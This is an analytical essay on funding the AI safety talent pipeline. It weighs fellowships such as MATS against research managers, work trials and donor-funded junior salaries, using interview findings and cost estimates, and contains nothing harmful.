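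## Moving resources from training to mentorship and hiring

New organisations rarely have anyone with time to supervise a beginner, and many established employers report the same problem. If supervision limits how many graduates the field can employ, donors might do more good by funding mentors, managers and first jobs than by funding more training.

### Why employers pass over beginners

Someone new to research needs help choosing a question, spotting a badly designed experiment and deciding when to abandon an idea. Each experienced researcher can give that help to only a few people before its quality falls. Employers whose researchers have reached this limit prefer applicants who can work alone. Beginners then can't get the experience they need to work alone and later supervise others, so the shortage of experienced people continues.

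Suppose a senior researcher can spare eight hours a week for supervision. A beginner needs four of those hours, while an experienced hire needs one and produces twice as much. The senior researcher could supervise two beginners or eight experienced people, and the experienced group would produce eight times as much. An employer with little senior time to spare would therefore choose experienced people even if they cost several times a beginner's salary. An employer that trains a beginner also risks losing them to a competitor, so employers will probably train fewer beginners than would be best for the field.

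Kidd gives a similar account in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The host has donated to MATS, and MATS sponsors the podcast. Kidd says a fast-growing organisation has to ask whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management. He mentions managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people each and one on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. A manager who gave each of 18 people an hour a week would use nearly half of a 40-hour week, which leaves little room for someone who needs four hours a week.

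The limit is not rigid, since Kidd also says that Anthropic's team is tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, is doubling. Hiring managers tell him they have the money and a clear need but that applicants fall short of their standard. That standard is partly a result of scarce supervision, because an employer whose senior staff had more time could accept people who need more help.

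### What employers told MATS

The main evidence for a supervision bottleneck comes from 23 interviews John Teichman conducted for MATS in late 2025. He spoke mostly to founders, hiring managers and team or programme leaders. Their employers included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance come from fewer interviews.

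Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions and gives almost no counts. MATS chose the organisations, and he interviewed people who hire or fund, so his explanation of why employers reject juniors reflects only their view. MATS benefits from his conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, and the report ends by inviting donations. But his finding that employers can't absorb the juniors already arriving is more credible because it is awkward for MATS, which is expanding.

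Interviewees preferred candidates they or a trusted colleague had worked with, because a bad hire would use up supervision they could not spare. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some large organisations had enough senior staff to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them, so more mentors would not help them.

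The organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years (about 2027 to 2030). They had found that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. They expected to value people who can choose research directions, make strategic judgements and direct AI systems. Most still wanted people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda.

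MATS had not formally assessed how well its previous report on hiring needs, from 2024, had held up, according to a reply to a reader's question. If the new forecast is right, money for junior jobs would do the most good where the work teaches people to evaluate research.

### Choosing better among the same candidates

Several of the interviewees' proposals would help employers decide whom to hire but wouldn't create any posts. Some suggested four-week work trials, which would show employers who can work well in their organisation. They thought trials could assess four to five times as many candidates as a fellowship, but would produce less research. That ratio is about right for desk space, since a desk that seats three fellows a year could seat 12 or 13 people for four weeks each. But someone has to introduce every newcomer to the work, so trials could take up more of senior staff's time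 than a fellowship does. Candidates with jobs would also struggle to take a month off.

Other organisations wanted longer evaluations because they said a three-month project is often too short to separate researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. A month may be enough to see whether someone codes well and gets on with colleagues, but you can't judge their independence until the mentor steps back. The MATS extension already provides a longer evaluation, and Kidd says about 75% of fellows go on to it.

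A standard assessment from each mentor would let employers compare fellows who worked with different mentors. It would cover research taste (the ability to pick promising directions), speed, communication and independence. Mentors have made similar assessments before. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors thought 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. These ratings may be too generous, because mentors like their fellows and want them to find work. MATS could check this by comparing old ratings with what the fellows went on to do, so that employers would know whose ratings to trust.

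Employers could also share lists of good candidates they had no room to hire. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that this is common in some industries, though hard to organise, and that organisations often repeat a full hiring process for very similar jobs. A shared list would save employers and candidates time. It should include only people an employer recommends, because if employers also shared rejections, one organisation's mistake could lead all the others to reject the same person.

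Better matching increases employment only by filling posts that would otherwise stay empty. If a tenth of the field's estimated 330 to 385 annual openings stay empty because employers can't tell who is suitable, perfect assessment would fill another 33 to 39 jobs a year. It would also put better-suited people in the other jobs and save some of the time senior staff now spend on hiring.

Interviewees also wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases, where they would have to understand and submit changes to other people's code. More fellows might then qualify for engineering work at AI companies. But those companies mostly assign their existing engineers to build safety methods into their products, so the training would probably lead to few additional hires.

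### Research managers

Research managers could create jobs for others if they free up enough of senior researchers' time. *What I like about MATS and research management*, written by a MATS staff member, says that a mentor there meets each fellow for 30 minutes a week by default and discusses only the research. A research manager helps with everything else.

In *About my Job*, former MATS research manager Cameron says he typically met each fellow for half an hour a week and spent about another hour on follow-up. He helped fellows plan experiments, prepare for mentor meetings, improve drafts and apply for jobs. For mentors, he summarised progress and dealt with practical problems so that their meetings could focus on research. He says a manager often doesn't need deep technical knowledge but must be willing to challenge weak plans, because too much encouragement early on can lead a fellow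 to run experiments that reveal nothing.

Research management is also a way into the field for experienced people. Cameron, who had spent ten years in technology jobs in finance, left MATS for a research management post at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has recruited research managers from teaching, research coordination and programme management. MATS asks for two to five years of relevant experience, so most new graduates would not qualify.

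*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* recommends contract work as a research manager to researchers who have published something but have no permanent job. On a three-month contract, they would work with five mentors and 15 to 20 fellows and could ask the mentors for references afterwards, but they would make no progress on their own research. The author has managed six research groups, is considering research management as a career, and says the post deliberately highlights its advantages.

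The published evidence on how much research managers help is modest and old. The median MATS fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort said that research management had let them get 10% more done and had gained them ten productive hours, and valued it at $1,000. MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager* (2026) lists pay of $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley. A manager earning $155,000 who supports 12 fellows in each of three cohorts a year costs about $4,300 per fellow in salary alone.

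The number of fellows per manager varies a lot. Another advertisement, MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, describes teams of three or four managers, led by a senior one, that support roughly 20 to 64 fellows. *Research Manager, AI Governance* advertises a part-time post guiding 8 to 14. Even if one manager supported 20 fellows per cohort, the salary cost would be about $2,600 per fellow, well above the value fellows reported. The case for research managers therefore depends on how much time they save mentors, and on whether mentors use that time to supervise more people. There seem to be no published figures on either.

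### First jobs, government placements and experienced recruits

A donor could create a junior post by paying an employer the first year's salary. To make sure the employer doesn't use the money for someone it would have hired anyway, the donor could require an additional post and a named supervisor. Kidd says that the MATS alumni counted as working in AI safety include independent researchers living on grants. If the same money paid for posts at an organisation instead, these researchers would also have colleagues and some supervision.

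Interviewees wanted governance programmes to place people in congressional offices, government agencies, think tanks or bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They thought this would be far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. A donor-funded placement adds a temporary job. Someone who then wins a permanent government post has probably displaced another applicant, but taxpayers pay the salary and the agency gains an employee who understands AI risk.

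Experienced recruits could ease the supervision shortage if they can manage others. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, offering a career-transition grant to those who want to move, and then matching them with co-founders. Its model is Praxis, a two-day event organised by people from the Generator Residency. The organisers used competition results to identify champion debaters, invited them directly, and have since helped interested participants with applications.

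A commenter on the proposal doubted that removing obstacles was wise, because they help select committed people. The commenter acknowledged that family responsibilities can stop even committed people, but also thought that most newcomers need guidance to understand unfamiliar ways of thinking. The number of jobs would grow only if the recruits started organisations or supervised others. A former engineering manager who can supervise three beginners relieves the shortage, whereas a communications specialist may compete for an existing job. In November 2025, Kidd said that MATS wanted to launch a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers, which is aimed more directly at the shortage.

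### A million dollars spent three ways

Some published costs allow a rough comparison of these options. In a November 2025 appeal for donations, Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. MATS has since raised its stipend, so a place may now cost more. A research manager earning $155,000 costs about $200,000 a year if employment costs add 30%. Kidd says FAR.AI pays research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000. A junior researcher earning $135,000, the midpoint of that range, would cost about $175,000 with the same 30% added.

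A million dollars would therefore buy 24 fellowship places, five research managers for a year, or first-year salaries for five or six junior researchers. How many more people get jobs as a result depends on what employers lack.

| Use of $1 million | If employers lack supervisors | If employers lack money | If employers lack suitable candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 fellowship places | 1 | 1 | 5 |
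| 5 research managers | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| First-year salaries | 0 | 5 or 6 | 0 |

The fellowship figures use the earlier assumption that a place raises a fellow's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, so about five of the 24 fellows enter because of the programme. If suitable candidates are scarce, all five fill jobs that would have stayed empty. Otherwise, four of the five take jobs that other candidates would have filled, and one leads to a new job.

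Each research manager in the table is assumed to spend 30 hours a week with juniors, but only a quarter of that time replaces a senior researcher's, so each manager frees seven and a half senior hours a week. If a junior employee needs four hours of senior time a week, the five managers let employers take on about nine more juniors, for a total of 14 jobs including the managers' own. If every hour with juniors replaced an hour of senior time, the total would be 42. Managers can save less senior time at fellowships, where mentors meet fellows for only half an hour a week.

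Paying those nine juniors would cost employers about $1.6 million. Including that, the 14 jobs cost about $185,000 each, slightly more than paying junior salaries directly. Funding research managers therefore creates more jobs per donated dollar only where employers have salary budgets they cannot use for lack of supervisors.

The managers and the donor-funded juniors need new funding after a year, while a fellow who gets an ordinary job may stay for several. If the five additional fellows in the last column each stayed four years, the field would gain 20 person-years of work, compared with five from the managers. If supervisors are scarce, one fellow for four years is still worth much less than 14 people for one year.

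The evidence does not show which column describes the whole field. Teichman's interviewees mostly lacked supervisors, some large organisations lacked permission to hire, and Kidd's contacts complained about candidates. A funder could learn more by randomly choosing some of the employers that want a research manager, paying for one at each, and counting how many juniors each employer hires over the next year.

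### Why cutting training might not help

Fellowships already provide mentorship, and they use very little senior time. A fellow who meets a mentor for half an hour a week over twelve weeks uses six hours of the mentor's time. If MATS cut a tenth of its planned 360 places a year, it would free 216 hours of mentors' time, about enough to supervise one junior employee for a year at four hours a week. Even if reading drafts and answering messages triples the time per fellow, the cut would free only enough for about three employees. It would also save nearly $1.5 million, enough for seven research managers, so the case for a shift has to rest on the money rather than the mentors' hours.

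Mentors for fellowships also seem easier to find than supervisors for permanent staff. On its *Summer 2025* page, MATS reports that 115 prospective mentors applied to a programme that supported about 100 fellows per cohort. Some applicants were probably unsuitable, but many experienced people will apparently give a few hours a week for three months even if they would not manage an employee.

Fellowships also serve as the long hiring trials that employers say they want, and a mentor may hire a good fellow directly. If donors cut fellowships to pay for separate work trials, they could lose the research that fellows produce and gain only quicker screening.

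Some current fellows will later become supervisors. If one in ten fellows in a cohort of 120 can each supervise two people after three years, that cohort adds supervision for 24 people. A smaller intake now would make the shortage of supervisors slightly worse around 2030, although this matters less to someone who expects AI to do most research by then.

Spending more cannot quickly increase the number of senior people. Kidd says that METR offers more than $300,000 for most roles, and higher pay might attract experienced researchers from outside AI safety. Within the field, though, higher pay mostly moves researchers from one employer to another. Research managers are easier to recruit because other professions teach the relevant skills, but they don't replace the judgement of an experienced researcher. Kidd also says that people with both management skill and research experience are very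 hard to find, and that organisations with 10 to 30 staff want them most.

Zurek found that some programmes leave places empty because they can't find enough suitable applicants. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts, which suggests that it still finds good applicants scarce. If so, additional supervisors might have too few suitable people to supervise. However, Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and a comment replying to an applicant suggested that the standard for the last person admitted had stayed about the same. Unfilled places also let donors move some money without turning anyone away, provided the programme has not already spent it on staff and offices.

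### What funders pay for now

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's grantmakers for AI. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal lists the team's biggest grantees, which include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the workspaces Constellation and LISA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, events run by FAR.AI and many university groups. Most of these recruit, train or connect people. Constellation and LISA also host working researchers, and MATS employs research managers, so some of the money already supports mentorship.

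The team's standing call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers training and mentorship programmes, events, groups, media and career advice. Neither research managers nor salaries for first jobs are listed, but the call is open to almost any project that increases the number of people working on these risks or supports those already doing so. A research manager at a fellowship would probably qualify. A junior researcher's salary might not, because the call is not primarily for direct work such as technical research, which other teams at Coefficient Giving fund.

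If the team moved a tenth of its 2025 spending, or $15 million, into first-year salaries, it could pay about 85 junior researchers. That equals 22 to 26% of the field's estimated annual openings. The same sum would pay for about 370 MATS places, roughly the programme's annual intake. The 85 posts would add to total hiring only if employers could supervise that many people and had not planned to hire them anyway.

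Bergal's March 2026 list of projects to fund is mostly outreach. She wants more writing and video about AI risk, retreats for students, workshops for policymakers and journalists, and larger events for newcomers. She also wants programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area, which could help with the shortage of experienced staff. A commenter on her post says much capacity-building effort is already moving towards policy researchers, operations staff, middle managers and recruiters.

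In July 2026, Coefficient Giving was also offering individuals funding for career development and transitions. A separate programme invited proposals from organisations that provide mentorship, advice and opportunities across several causes, according to *Request for proposals effective careers*. In governance, Coefficient Giving closed its open call in January 2026. According to its *Request for Proposals*, more of its staff would now look for important gaps themselves, and it expected its giving in this area to keep growing.

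AI companies also pay for fellowships and supply the mentors. Anthropic has hosted more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. OpenAI is running a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027. Both companies can observe a fellow for months before deciding whether to offer a job. They can also afford to fund these programs themselves, which leaves charitable donors more money for employers that can't.

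*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by Coefficient Giving staff, reports that the organization routinely finishes hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than planned. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money usually sits unspent for another year. That $30 million would cover about 170 first-year salaries of $175,000.
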